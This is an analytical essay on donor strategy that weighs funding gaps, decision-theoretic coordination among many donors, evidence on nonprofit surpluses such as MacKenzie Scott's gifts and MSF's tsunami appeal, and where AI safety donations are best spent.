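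Real funders can talk to each other, so the 1 in 16 figure is not a forecast. GiveWell thinks Alice and Bob should be honest about their plans and pay half each. This can be awkward, as GiveWell found in 2014 when a donor told it they planned to give $1 million to SCI, a charity that treats parasitic worms. GiveWell thought SCI should raise at most $6.3 million, while the donor would have liked $8.3 million.

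If GiveWell had fully used this information, it would have sent $1 million less of other people's money to SCI. SCI would then have raised $6.3 million, the same as if the donor had given nothing. If the donor had kept quiet until the end of the season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell set the target halfway between, at $6.8 million, so that donors would still have a reason to share their plans.

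It also had Good Ventures announce its grants before most individuals gave, so that nobody gained by waiting to see what the foundation would do. Good Ventures couldn't be the funder of last resort that season, because it had already committed its money.

GiveWell's *Good Ventures and giving now vs. later* (2015) describes a version of the splitting rule meant to keep individuals giving too. GiveWell set the foundation's total at the cost of filling all of the most important gaps or half of a wider set, whichever was larger. The first amount was $24.9 million and the second about $44.4 million, so GiveWell recommended the second.

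Even this rule would have penalized a charity for saving money. GiveWell's *Our updated top charities for giving season 2015* (2015) calculates a $50.3 million funding gap for the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The deals it was negotiating would cost $70.4 million, and it would have $20.1 million available. If it had saved another $5 million, its gap would have been $5 million smaller, and Good Ventures, which was paying half, would have given $2.5 million less.

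The economist Nageeb Ali told Open Philanthropy (2016) that splitting was a defensible solution, partly because it doesn't require talks with each donor. *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding* objects that a foundation has no reason to start holding back if other donors haven't. It also argues that Good Ventures was so much larger than the other donors that its fair share was probably over 80%. GiveWell and Good Ventures gave up splitting in 2016, when the foundation began setting a budget that didn't depend on the size of the gaps.

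### Paying for work already done

Retrospective funding avoids the problem of gaps because the donor doesn't need to know which work is at risk. A director has no reason to leave her core budget unfunded, and her savings don't count against her. Zvi would give people who have done exceptional work more support than the expected value of their next project justifies, and would stop making them prove their cost-effectiveness every year.

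A reward can affect only decisions people make after they come to expect it. Suppose a researcher would give up $50,000 in income to try a project with a one in five chance of success. If donors are sure to reward success, a reward of $250,000 covers her loss on average. If she thinks they have only a one in ten chance of rewarding it, the reward would have to be $2.5 million. This is why Zvi hopes for "a tradition and expectation" that people who make big contributions will be rewarded. A surprise gift can't affect the work it rewards, but it can help start that tradition.

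Donors can also announce their terms in advance. *GiveWell — Top Charity "Participation" Grants* (Good Ventures, 2016) describes a $500,000 grant that let GiveWell offer charities $100,000 each. To qualify, a charity had to complete the first round of the 2017 evaluation, let GiveWell publish a write-up and look promising enough for a second round. When charities decided whether the evaluation was worth their time, they could therefore count on the money if they qualified.

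A reward also has to reach the person whose decision the donor wants to influence. A gift to a nonprofit pays for its work, so it makes up for a founder's personal sacrifice only if he cares about that work or takes a larger salary. This weakens the case for rewarding the AI Futures Project. Zvi's other suggestion, unconditional grants to individuals, would avoid the problem.

Past success is useful evidence about a group, but it's easy to give it too much weight. Suppose half of all groups succeed at 80% of their projects and the other half at 20%. A group whose first project succeeded has an 80% chance of being one of the better ones. Its next project therefore has a 68% chance of success (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 50% for an unknown group.

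An ordinary estimate of marginal value should already include that 18-point advantage. Anything a donor gives beyond what that estimate justifies can do good only by encouraging future work. A group with an excellent record may also have already funded its best work.

### Do careful donors already count this?

A defender of the marginal view can reply that Zvi is criticizing a careless version of it. A complete estimate of a gift's impact includes its effects on how organizations behave later. GiveWell considered some of these effects in its 2015 recommendations. It wanted each top charity to receive at least $1 million, to give other organizations a reason to meet its standards.

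GiveWell therefore ranked $1 million for GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people, ahead of $43.8 million for the Against Malaria Foundation's ordinary work. It did so even though it estimated that mosquito nets did about ten times as much good per dollar as cash. So donors can consider the marginal effect of their gifts and still give up a good deal of direct impact to create better incentives.

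But even GiveWell, which had a research staff, didn't estimate in its post how many new charities the $1 million would attract. An individual donor who can't estimate an incentive will probably leave it out, which amounts to setting it at zero. Zvi's advice is useful to her as a rule of thumb, and she can follow the core of it without any calculation by treating every organization as if it had covered its best work first.

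Another objection is that one small donor barely affects anyone's incentives. That is true, but her gift also does only a little good directly, so its effect on incentives may still matter in comparison. In the earlier example, the world gained 2 units of good a year once the director stopped endangering her core. If 500 people each give $1,000, and the director responds in proportion to how many of them refuse to reward the tactic, each person's share of that gain is 0.004 units a year. The same $1,000 given to the group down the road does 0.01 units of good. After three years, each donor's share would total 0.012 units, more than the good done by the gift itself.

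But the director probably won't respond in proportion. She sees whether $1,000 arrived but rarely learns the donor's reasons. If two foundations provide 90% of her budget, she will plan around what they reward. If a small donor has a tenth of the proportional effect, the incentive adds only 4% a year to the value of the donor's gift. The donor could increase the effect by sending the director a short note explaining her decision.

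This calculation gives little support to overfunding. The donor gets the 2 units by refusing to reward a director for leaving her core unfunded, and the donor's money still goes to the group that can do 5 units of good with it. If donors value the appeal at 3 whether or not the core is funded, the director no longer gains by endangering it, and nobody has to give her a surplus. She needs a further reward only if she loses something by protecting the core, for example because funders cut their grants when they see her savings. A donor can correct for that by ignoring the savings and judging the next project on its merits.

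## Choosing as one of many similar donors

A small donor rarely influences an organization alone, but many people with similar views may be making the same choice. Zvi seems to have them in mind when he tells donors not to think only on the margin and adds, in the same heading, "and Also Use Decision Theory". He doesn't explain there which theory he means or how to use it. He probably means that a donor should choose as if she were setting a rule for everyone who reasons as she does. If they all wait for someone else to fill a gap, nobody fills it, so "give only when no one else will" is a bad rule, even though each of them can defend her own decision to wait.

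### Three ways to judge a choice

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, compare three theories of rational choice using a game for two players who can't communicate. If both cooperate, each gets $1 million. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The players are psychological twins and know that they reason in the same way.

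Under causal decision theory, a person judges an act by what it would cause. Neither twin can affect the other's choice, and each gets an extra $1,000 by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect, and each ends up with $1,000.

According to evidential decision theory, people should choose the act that would be the best news. A twin who cooperates learns that the other has probably cooperated too, so under this theory the twin should cooperate. But people can't always bring about what their acts are evidence for. In one thought experiment, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Under the standard form of evidential decision theory, people shouldn't smoke, because smoking is a sign of the lesion, even though giving up smoking wouldn't remove it.

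Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, in which a person asks which output of their decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. The twins use the same procedure, so if it leads one to cooperate, the other cooperates too. A lesion doesn't use anyone's decision procedure, so smoking is acceptable under this theory. Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly and do the same sum, they give the same answer, although neither affects the other. If both are also pink, that is only a coincidence, and buying a green one instead wouldn't change the other's color.

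Two donors who weigh the same evidence and reach the same conclusion are like calculators doing the same sum. Giving in the same week because of a tax deadline doesn't show that donors reason alike.

The twins care only about their own money, whereas many donors want the same things. Derek Parfit points out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a moral theory can't produce this kind of dilemma if it gives everyone common aims. When two donors agree on the value of every use of their money, neither gains by leaving the other to pay. Zvi's word "defecting" fits better when donors agree on the best use of their money but disagree about the next best, as in the earlier game between two funders. In that game, funders who reasoned causally each paid three quarters of the time, but two who knew that they reasoned alike would always pay.

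### When only the group makes a difference

In the chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", Parfit argues that people go wrong when they look only at the effects of single acts. In his example, two men shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither man made the victim worse off, given what the other did. It would be absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly, so Parfit says that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

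The same can be true of good acts. In another of his examples, it takes the weight of four people on a platform to raise a lift and save a hundred trapped miners. Five people step onto it. Any four would be enough, so no one of them is needed, but together the five save the miners. Likewise, when gifts add up to more than a project costs, the donors together pay for it even if no single gift was necessary.

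Parfit also describes a case that counts against overfunding, in which a rescuer could save ten other people by herself. If she knows that four others will go to the platform, she should leave the miners to them. If she joined them, she could claim a fifth of the credit for saving a hundred lives, but the ten people would die.

He makes a similar point about altruists who each pour a pint of water into a cart for wounded men in a desert. The cart holds a thousand pints. Once it is full, another pint only makes a pint overflow, so someone who knows this has no moral reason to add hers. More generally, nobody has a moral reason to join a group that she believes is already too large, or would be if she joined. The altruists who came earlier still acted rightly, because they had no reason to expect anyone else to bring more water. A donor who can see that an organization's budget and reserve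 are full is like someone who arrives at a full cart, except that the organization can save her $1,000, while the spilled water is lost.

Parfit later changed his mind about groups. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, Parfit (1988) writes that "the mistake was mine" and that the expected effects of single acts are enough. His example there is a flooded mine in which the trapped men are equally likely to be in either of two shafts. Closing the first gate saves ten men if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine men wherever they are. You should close the third gate, even though you know that closing one of the other two would save an extra life.

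A modest surplus can be reasonable for the same reason. Less money may turn out to have been enough, but the donors had to decide before anyone knew the total.

### A thousand donors and one gap

Imagine that 1,000 donors who can't communicate with each other have $1,000 each, and an organization is $500,000 short. If all of them wait, they raise nothing, but if all of them give, they raise $1 million, and half of it is surplus.

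They would do better if each gave with some probability p, as if she had tossed a weighted coin. The total would then average $1 million × p, with a standard deviation of

$1,000 × √(1,000 × p × (1 − p))

With p at 0.5, the total averages exactly $500,000 with a standard deviation of about $16,000, so the donors fall short nearly half the time. To fill the gap about 98% of the time, they need to raise the average by about two standard deviations, which requires a p of about 0.532 and produces an average surplus of $32,000, or 6% of the gap. Filling it 99.9% of the time requires a p of 0.548 and produces an average surplus of about $48,000.

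Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a small shortfall does. As in the earlier example, suppose $1,000 does an average of 2.5 units of good when it funds the organization's planned work, 0.4 when it is surplus, and 1.5 when it goes to the donors' best alternative. Compared with the alternative, $1,000 that helps fill the gap does 1 unit more good, and $1,000 of surplus does 1.1 units less. If the organization can make good use of partial funding, the donors do best when they fall short about 52% of the time (1.1/2.1). A p of 0.5 comes very close to that, with an average surplus of about zero.

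Now suppose the organization can't start the work until it has the full $500,000, and until then its money does only 0.4 units per $1,000. The best p is then about 0.54, and the donors fill the gap just over 99% of the time, with an average surplus of about $40,000. They should therefore aim for a surplus when falling slightly short would stop the work, but not when it would only make the work a little smaller.

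A causal donor can reach the same answer. If she thinks each of the other 999 donors will give with probability p = 0.5, there is a 2.5% chance that exactly 499 of them will give and her $1,000 will complete the sum. Her gift is then worth about 27 units in expectation, far more than the 1.5 units it would be worth elsewhere. As p rises above 0.5, her gift is less likely to be decisive, and at about 0.54 it is worth the same as the alternative. This p is also the best one for the group, because the donors all want the same outcome.

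The theories lead to different decisions if she is certain that everyone else will wait. Her gift can't complete the sum, so under causal decision theory she should wait too, and if a thousand donors think this way, the gap stays open. A donor who follows functional decision theory and knows that the others reason as she does will see that they are all waiting for the same reason, and will look for a better rule.

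The donors could avoid tossing coins if each gave $500. That fills the gap exactly if there are 1,000 of them, but in practice nobody knows how many similar donors there are. The table uses illustrative numbers to show how much surplus they need under different kinds of uncertainty.

| What each donor does | What is uncertain | Average surplus if they fill the gap 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gives $500 | Nothing, since there are exactly 1,000 donors | $0 |
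| Gives $1,000 with probability 0.532 | Which donors will give | $32,000 |
| Gives $1,000 with probability of about 0.61 | Also how far news or a popular blog post moves everyone's probability (standard deviation of 5 percentage points) | $107,000 |
| Gives $629 | How many donors there are (1,000 on average, with a standard deviation of 100) | $129,000 |

The $32,000 figure depends on donors' choices varying independently. If a shared influence, such as a blog post they all read, makes them all more or less generous at once, the total is much harder to predict and they may need a larger surplus.

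The same reasoning counts against large surpluses. Suppose all 1,000 donors favour one famous organization, and each thinks overfunding it by $1,000 would do little harm. Together they overfund it by $500,000, which does 550 fewer units of good than giving that surplus to their best alternative. The work they wanted to fund does 1,250 units of good. If 3,000 donors reason this way, the surplus is $2.5 million.

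A donor who reasons from what similar donors would do together has to count the surplus that their combined gifts would create. Zvi's readers may be such a group. If 500 of them each gave $1,000 to the AI Futures Project, they would add $500,000 to an organization that he lists as needing nothing at present.

### How alike are donors?

The functional argument is only as strong as the link between one donor's reasoning and the others'. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends causal decision theory, but also shows how to calculate what one person's choice reveals about others. Suppose a donor knows as much about similar people as if she had watched 2a of them choose and half had given. Before she decides, she puts the chance that any other donor will give at 50%. Her estimate rises by 1/(4a + 2) if she gives and falls by the same amount if she doesn't.

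If she has watched 20 people, the two estimates differ by 4.8 percentage points, so her gift is evidence of about 48 more gifts from the 999 other donors, worth $48,000. If she has watched 1,000 people, it is evidence of only one more. Neal points out that if she already knows the probability with which each person independently gives, her choice is no evidence about theirs. In the coin-tossing example, decision theory can help the donors choose p, but once everyone has settled on p, one donor's toss is likewise no evidence about the others' tosses.

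A donor shouldn't count the $48,000 as an effect of her gift. In Neal's view, people may choose alike because of shared influences such as education, and nobody can change those influences by choosing differently. A donor who follows evidential decision theory would count the extra gifts, but they would weigh against giving if the organization was already likely to reach its target.

Functional decision theory counts only the gifts that depend on the same reasoning as hers, and it's hard to say which those are. Yudkowsky and Soares don't commit to a method for identifying this dependence. They also admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of what would follow if a fixed decision procedure gave a different answer than it does. They call this gap the theory's main drawback compared with causal decision theory.

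Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that the theory extends to human problems and tests it against rival theories in a computer model of evolution. But a donor can't use such a model to learn how many people share her reasoning.

The number is probably small. Few people use decision theory to choose a charity. Many give to a friend's project or follow a recommendation, and they would do the same whatever she concluded. Even people who accept the same argument may rank organizations differently. Zvi encourages this by telling donors to rely on their own view of what matters and to favour good work that others don't know about. If his readers follow that advice, they are less likely to overfund the same organization.

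Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 donors reason as she does. Her choice doesn't determine what the other 950 give, so she has to predict it. If she expects them to give $480,000 in total, the 50 should give the remaining $20,000, or $400 each. If she expects them to give $600,000, the 50 should give all their money elsewhere.

A functional donor therefore still has to consider marginal value, but for her group's $50,000 instead of her own $1,000. That can change her decision when $50,000 would pay for something that $1,000 can't. Thinking this way gives her no reason to support an organization that couldn't use $50,000 well.

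### Ways to coordinate

Donors can avoid much of this guesswork with arrangements that work even if they reason differently from one another. One is a conditional gift, which takes effect only if the total given reaches a minimum. Manifund, a website for funding projects, lets donors give this way.

Refunding donors when an appeal fails is important. Parfit describes cases where someone who tries for a better outcome achieves nothing alone but does no harm. She may as well try, in case enough others do the same. If trying alone would make the outcome even slightly worse, she first needs to know what the others will do. An ordinary gift can do this, because $1,000 spent on a failed appeal can't help anyone else. A refundable gift mostly avoids the problem, though the donor may have to wait for her money.

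*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) offers some theoretical support for conditions, though in a different setting. It studies a game in which people submit strategies in advance, and some of them want to maximize everyone's total welfare. Some of its calculations treat these altruists as choosing individually, and others have them ask what "authors like me" should submit. Both methods favour conditional altruism.

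Parfit discusses an older version of the idea, in which each person promises to help if everyone else makes the same promise. He notes that large groups will rarely get everyone to agree. An appeal that needs 500 gifts from 1,000 possible donors is easier, because no single refusal can stop it.

A minimum doesn't prevent overfunding, though. If 1,000 donors each pledge $1,000 towards a minimum of $500,000, the organization still receives $1 million. It could also set a maximum of $500,000 and return $500 to each donor. Donors also have to trust the stated minimum, because an organization that would go ahead with $300,000 may claim to need $500,000.

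A published running total helps with both problems, since donors can see the remaining gap and stop when the organization reaches its target. If gifts arrive one at a time, the surplus can't exceed the last gift. But people can learn more by waiting, so many may decide near the end. MIRI has seen a late rush of gifts. If $50,000 is missing in the last hour and 200 people each give $1,000 before the page updates, they create a surplus of $150,000. The total is more useful if it includes grants that funders have promised but not yet paid.

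With a pooled fund, one manager sees all the money and decides where it goes. She could give the organization exactly $500,000 of the donors' $1 million and the rest to the best alternative, for a total of 2,000 units of good. If the donors instead all gave to their favourite organization, they would do about 550 fewer units of good. With the best coin-tossing rule, they would do only about 50 fewer, even if the work needs the full $500,000. So if the manager's choices did 3% less good than the donors' own, the fund would do slightly worse than coin-tossing but far better than if all the donors gave to their favourite.

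Zvi thinks organizations that pass donations on to other groups are reasonable picks for people who don't want to do much research, especially if their gifts are small. He also worries about donors leaving too many decisions to large institutions. A fund's managers can coordinate its donors' gifts, but if the managers share a misjudgment about an organization, it affects how every donor's money is used.

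In a donor lottery, a random draw instead picks one donor to decide where everyone's money goes. If 1,000 people put in $1,000 each, each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of directing the whole $1 million, so on average each still directs $1,000.

The lottery winner can ask the organization how much it needs, give exactly that much and look for good uses for the rest. She also has more reason to do research. If 40 hours of her time are worth $2,000, that is twice her original gift but only 0.2% of the pot. Donors can take part without reasoning alike, but they need to trust the draw and accept that the winner may fund something they dislike. People outside the lottery may also give to the same organization, so the winner should check its latest total before she gives.

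A few donors who know each other can coordinate by talking. Zvi recommends comparing notes with people you trust, particularly if you work at an AI company. Ten colleagues who each plan to give $25,000 have $250,000 between them, enough to fully fund many of the organizations in his "low" band. If they find that all ten have chosen one that needs only $100,000, they can give it $10,000 each and give the other $150,000 elsewhere.

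## What a surplus costs: idle money, loose spending and better uses elsewhere

The ten colleagues sent $150,000 elsewhere because their favourite organization did not need it. Critics of overfunding think a donor should do the same with $1,000, for three reasons. Money beyond what an organization plans to spend tends to sit in the bank. An organization with more than it needs can become careless about pay, overheads and weak projects. Another group could have spent the money this month.

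These losses can occur together. A $1,000 surplus might sit unspent for five years and then go to something the organization would once have rejected, while a researcher elsewhere went without a salary.

### How long surplus money waits

In *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, Core, Guay and Verdi (2006) used the tax returns of 8,727 American nonprofits from 1992 to 2001 to study groups with unusually large savings. They predicted how much cash and investments each group would hold relative to its yearly expenses, based on its size, access to loans, state, industry and income fluctuations. They counted anything above the prediction as excess.

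They then followed each organization from when it first entered the top quarter for excess savings. A year later 74.7% were still in the top quarter, and five years later 62.2% were. The comparable five-year figure for companies with excess cash is 39%.

Some of these organizations were saving for something. Where the excess was temporary, spending on programmes and investment in buildings and equipment grew faster over the next two years. Where it persisted, Core and colleagues detected no extra growth over two years. At the illustrative rates used earlier, $1,000 held for five years before being spent does as much good as $457 spent immediately if projects lose 10% of their value a year, or $130 if they lose 30%.

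More recent evidence comes from MacKenzie Scott's giving. She gave more than $19 billion to over 2,000 organizations in about five years, and most of the gifts were unexpected and had no conditions on how or when to spend them. *Breaking the Mold* (Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues, 2025) surveyed leaders of 813 recipients for the Center for Effective Philanthropy, which advises donors. It also compared recipients' tax returns with those of similar nonprofits that got nothing from her. The median gift was $5 million, or 77% of the recipient's budget for the previous year.

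Organizations that received their gift in 2020 had spent a median of 60% of it by the summer of 2024. Suppose a gift is spent at that pace, 15% of it at the end of each year until it runs out in the seventh. At the lower of the two loss rates, it does 57% as much good as it would have done if spent immediately, and at the higher rate, 28% as much.

That probably overstates the loss, because recipients' total spending rose by nearly 50% within two years, versus about 25% in the comparison group. On the median budget of $7 million, the difference is roughly $1.75 million a year, about a third of the median gift. Some organizations seem to have saved Scott's money and spent their other income more freely. One leader used the gift to pay off debt and build an endowment, which freed money in the ordinary budget for better pay and free health insurance.

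Scott's team chose organizations with stable finances and experienced leaders, so some of them would have grown faster than their peers anyway. The two-year figures also cover only 512 recipients. Even so, well-run organizations don't always leave a large surplus idle.

### Does plenty make organizations careless?

A company with too much cash can pay it to shareholders, but a nonprofit has no owners, and its donors can't demand their money back. Core and colleagues therefore suspected that managers might keep large savings for their own benefit. Organizations in the top quarter for excess savings spent a smaller share of their budgets on programmes, by 1.77 percentage points, and paid their chief executives about 8% more.

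Suppose excess savings do cause these differences. For an organization that spends $2 million a year, 1.77 points is $35,400. If it takes an extra $1 million in the bank to cause that much loose spending, each $1,000 of the surplus accounts for about $35 a year, or $177 over five years. Leaving that $1,000 idle would be the bigger problem, because the wait costs $543 over the same period, even at the lower loss rate.

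The differences may have other causes, though. The prediction explains only about 24% of the variation in savings, so the "excess" includes savings held for sensible reasons that the prediction leaves out. The share of spending that goes to programmes is also a poor measure of waste, because hiring a competent accountant lowers it even when the organization needs one. Most of the nonprofits studied had over $10 million in assets, and more than 60% of the observations came from health and education.

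Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms"*, repeated the analysis and again found higher pay at nonprofits with excess savings. But when they changed the statistical model to fit the theory better, the results reversed, and excess savings went with a larger share of spending on programmes, faster growth and falling pay. Because the result depends so much on the choice of model, it is weak evidence that surpluses make organizations careless.

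The recipients of Scott's money reported few problems. In the survey by Smith Arrillaga and colleagues, 81% of leaders said they had no difficulty receiving or using the gift, and 2% reported a major one. About two thirds had hired staff with the money, usually two people, and 2% of those organizations had failed to keep the new positions. More than 60% of foundation leaders worried that recipients would face a sudden drop in funding when the money ran out, but only 7% of recipients expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs.

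These answers come from people judging their own decisions, and 32% had collected no information on what the gift achieved for the people they serve. The Center for Effective Philanthropy had received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study. The Center couldn't check whether organizations that had trouble with the money were less likely to reply.

The first two rounds of the study had similar results. Fortune (2022) reported that 277 of more than 700 organizations answered the first survey, and that fears about the gifts were largely unfounded. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Fears That Charities Can’t Handle MacKenzie Scott Donations Are Unfounded, Study Finds* (2023) describes the same pattern in the second. The results are less likely to be a fluke because they were repeated, but all three rounds relied on leaders' own accounts.

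The evidence is mixed for Zvi's claim that surplus money relieves fundraising pressure. In the surveys, over a third of leaders felt less burned out after the gift, and nearly 40% intended to stay in their jobs longer. Half said that fundraising had become easier, and 13% said it had become harder. But the tax returns show that recipients' fundraising spending grew by 40% in two years, while it stayed about the same at comparable nonprofits. Leaders seem to have worried less about money while their organizations put more effort into raising it.

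Other funders mostly kept giving. Only 7% of leaders said a funder had told them it was stopping because of Scott's gift. Among foundation leaders, 53% feared that others would think recipients no longer needed money, but just 16% said they themselves would be less likely to give. Funders may be more likely to stop giving in AI safety, where a few funders know the same organizations well.

### When a charity says it has enough

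About a week after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which sends medical teams to emergencies, asked donors to stop giving for tsunami relief. It estimated that it had over €40 million, enough for its likely costs. Donations still reached about €100 million, according to MSF's *Asian tsunami three months financial overview*, of which MSF had budgeted €25.57 million for the affected countries.

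Local medical staff had already met many of the urgent needs there, and MSF left long-term reconstruction to governments and development organizations. MSF could have found ways to spend more, but it thought that expanding in one place because money was available would be "unethical and inefficient" while other crises were short of money. The €100 million was more than twice what MSF had budgeted in 2004 for its emergency work in Darfur, Sudan.

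MSF therefore asked donors for permission to use their gifts elsewhere. *Post tsunami six months financial overview* reports that, six months after the tsunami, MSF could use 52% of the money for other emergencies and had refunded 1%. CMAJ (2005), the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, reported that 90% of donors in Canada agreed to give to MSF's general emergency fund instead, which brought in about $4.9 million. But CMAJ also quoted the director of MSF Canada, who called the policy "controversial" even within the organization, and the Los Angeles Times' *Charities Debate When to Say They Have Enough* reported that some agencies feared any mention of a limit would scare donors away.

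This is a clear example of money that would do more good elsewhere, but the surplus existed only because donors had given for one disaster. MSF worked in more than 70 countries and could move the money to places such as Darfur as soon as donors agreed. A small AI safety group with one line of research has no other program to move money to, so it would have to find new work, keep the money or pass it on to another group.

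The donors' reaction suggests that a director who admits to having enough money may lose fewer supporters than she fears. But most of these donors let MSF keep their money for its other work, which doesn't show that they would have given to a different charity.

### What large windfalls show about small surpluses

Scott's median gift equalled 77% of a year's budget. A $1,000 donation to an organization that spends $2 million a year is 0.05%, so relative to budget, Scott's median gift was about 1,500 times as large. Unlike a $1,000 donation, a windfall on that scale, like the money that the 2014 Ice Bucket Challenge brought to the ALS Association, requires the board to plan how many people to hire, how fast to grow and what to do when the money runs out.

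A small surplus therefore poses few of the dangers foundation leaders worry about. It also brings few of the benefits, such as the freedom to take new risks, which about half of the surveyed leaders reported.

The evidence on waiting applies better to small gifts, because a board's savings policy covers all of the organization's unrestricted money. If the organization has held excess savings for years, it will probably save another $1,000 gift too. The larger studies also become more relevant when many donors act alike, since five hundred gifts of $1,000 would give the same organization a surplus worth a quarter of its budget.

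### Competing uses within AI safety

Whether a surplus is worth keeping depends on what else the money could do. Some donors think political advocacy is much shorter of money than research, partly because of American tax law. A charity registered under section 501(c)(3) can do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby without limit, but gifts to it aren't tax-deductible, and private foundations face extra rules if they fund one.

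By one count, the AI industry spent over $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest 501(c)(4) devoted to AI safety spent $310,000. A donor can't tell from these totals how much good the next dollar would do. If influence depends on the safety side's share of all lobbying money, another $1 million against the industry's $100 million would raise that share from 0.3% to 1.3%. If the industry had spent only $10 million, the same $1 million would raise the share from 3% to 11.6%, an increase almost nine times as large. On this simple model, each dollar buys less influence against a well-funded opponent.

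Restrictions on other funders are a better argument. If many foundations can't or won't pay for lobbying, individuals who pay for it displace little other funding. The same is true of gifts to candidates, because the law limits how much any one person can give, so a billionaire can't fill the gap alone.

Policy work in general may be less neglected than lobbying. One search of Coefficient Giving's 2025 grants found only three for AI policy among 158, but a reader then named five others, each over $1 million. Lobbying is hard for outsiders to judge because much of it happens in private. One of the better-known lobbying groups also accepts only gifts of $100,000 or more.

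The lost tax deduction matters less to small donors than to rich ones. For an American with an income of $5 million, giving $1 million to a charity costs about $659,000 after federal tax, the same as giving $659,000 to a lobbying group. But since 2026, people who itemize their deductions get nothing for gifts up to 0.5% of their income. An itemizer who earns $200,000 and gives $1,000 in total gets no federal deduction, whether the money goes to a charity or a lobbying group.

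Other groups are short of money because the largest funder isn't a good fit for them. Coefficient Giving says that some conservative organizations might do useful work on AI policy but fall outside what Good Ventures will support. A group working on European policy may also need European donors to be credible. Someone who helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated in early 2025 that groups in such categories could reach only about a quarter of the available money, and that their projects had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get funded.

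In October 2025, Coefficient made a larger claim, that it could typically offer outside donors opportunities "2-5x as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding". It gave several reasons but no calculation. Outside money may do more because Good Ventures turns down some excellent opportunities and because Coefficient, by its own admission, has blind spots, such as having been slow to expand its support for technical research.

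It also argued that the whole field is underfunded, since climate philanthropy receives about 20 times as much. But underfunding would make Good Ventures' next grant more valuable too, so it can't explain a difference between the two.

Coefficient also cites matching, because an outside dollar can bring in about a dollar from Good Ventures. In the earlier example of a group short of money, a matched dollar was worth 1.2, or 1.5 times the 0.8 that Good Ventures' dollar would have achieved elsewhere. Forgetting to subtract that 0.8 would give 2.5 times, which is within Coefficient's range. Nobody outside Coefficient can tell whether it subtracted the 0.8.

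Coefficient benefits if donors believe the claim, because it advises them and wants more of them. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*, the funding it directed from donors other than Good Ventures more than doubled in 2025, to over $200 million. But the claim is more than advertising, because making it means admitting that Coefficient's main partner leaves very good work unfunded. Coefficient offers this advice to people who give at least $250,000 a year, however. A donor with $1,000 has to find such opportunities herself or through a fund, and may not do as well.

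The multiple can also fall quickly when more money arrives. *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell USD1 billion* quotes Coefficient as conceding that a grant of that size would lower the value of further gifts that GiveWell directs. Money from Anthropic's shareholders could likewise lower the value of further gifts to AI safety.

A shortage of people limits the alternatives as well. Coefficient says in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* that most useful activities in the field have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. Grantmakers are still scarce too, and according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring round for them had to extend its deadline in May 2026 because too few people applied. A donor who already knows a good small group can help it while it waits for a foundation's attention.

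### Giving now or saving

A donor can also keep her money and give it later. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that large donors should invest most of their money now and give it away when AI begins to improve itself very quickly. By then their investments may have grown enormously, and AI systems may do much of the work that charities now pay people to do. He would still fund the best opportunities available today. In a draft, he reportedly suggested that a large donor might give about 5% of her current charitable budget before the end of 2029. Critics who had seen the draft preferred 30% to 50%.

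Zvi rejects waiting to give. He thinks money given later will be "vastly less impactful", because by then humanity will either have lost or be winning with plenty of funding.

The critics mainly argue that future donors already own shares in AI companies, so if a patient donor's investments do well, theirs will too, and she will be competing with much more money. Suppose her $1,000 doubles in three years, while yearly funding for the field grows from $1 billion to $4 billion. If returns are logarithmic, each dollar will do a quarter as much good as it does today, so her $2,000 will achieve half of what $1,000 would achieve now. MacAskill could reply that AI will make the work cheaper. If a dollar buys three times as much research by then, her $2,000 will achieve 1.5 times as much as $1,000 would now. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether AI will make safety work cheaper faster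 than new donors use up the best opportunities, and partly about whether there will still be time to act.

When a small donor gives to an organization with a full reserve, the money is still being saved, but the organization controls it. If she kept the $1,000, she could give it in three years to whichever group needed it most then. One grantmaker at Coefficient was saving for this reason. They often saw very good work that large funders couldn't support, or couldn't support quickly enough, and hoped to make a five-figure gift when they found the right case.

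A donor who saves money to give later may end up spending it on something else. If that is more likely than the organization closing or changing course, giving now may be safer. An unspent reserve can also protect staff in a crisis. But even a patient donor has little reason to add to a full reserve if she trusts herself to give later.

### The full comparison

The earlier formula combined s, the value of a surplus dollar, with b, the value of a displaced dollar, and f, the displacement share. It can now include r, the fundraising cost saved on each displaced dollar. Each dollar of a surplus gift is then worth

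(1 − f)·s + f·(b + r)

Let a be the value of a dollar given to the donor's best alternative, measured, like s and b, against a dollar of the organization's planned work. With s at 0.7, b at 0.8, f at 0.6 and r at 0.04, the surplus gift is worth 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.84, or 0.784 per dollar. If a is 1, a $1,000 gift to the organization produces about $216 less value than the same gift to the alternative.

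Coefficient's claim would make the loss much larger. If displaced money goes to Good Ventures' marginal grants, b is the value of those grants, and an alternative 2 to 5 times as good as them is worth 1.6 to 4 per dollar. By adding to the surplus instead, the donor would lose between about half and four fifths of the value the gift could have had. The cases in the table are invented.

| Case | Value per dollar | Share of value lost if a = 1 | If a = 1.6 | If a = 4 |
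|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.784 | 22% | 51% | 80% |
| Other donors don't react (f = 0) | 0.70 | 30% | 56% | 83% |
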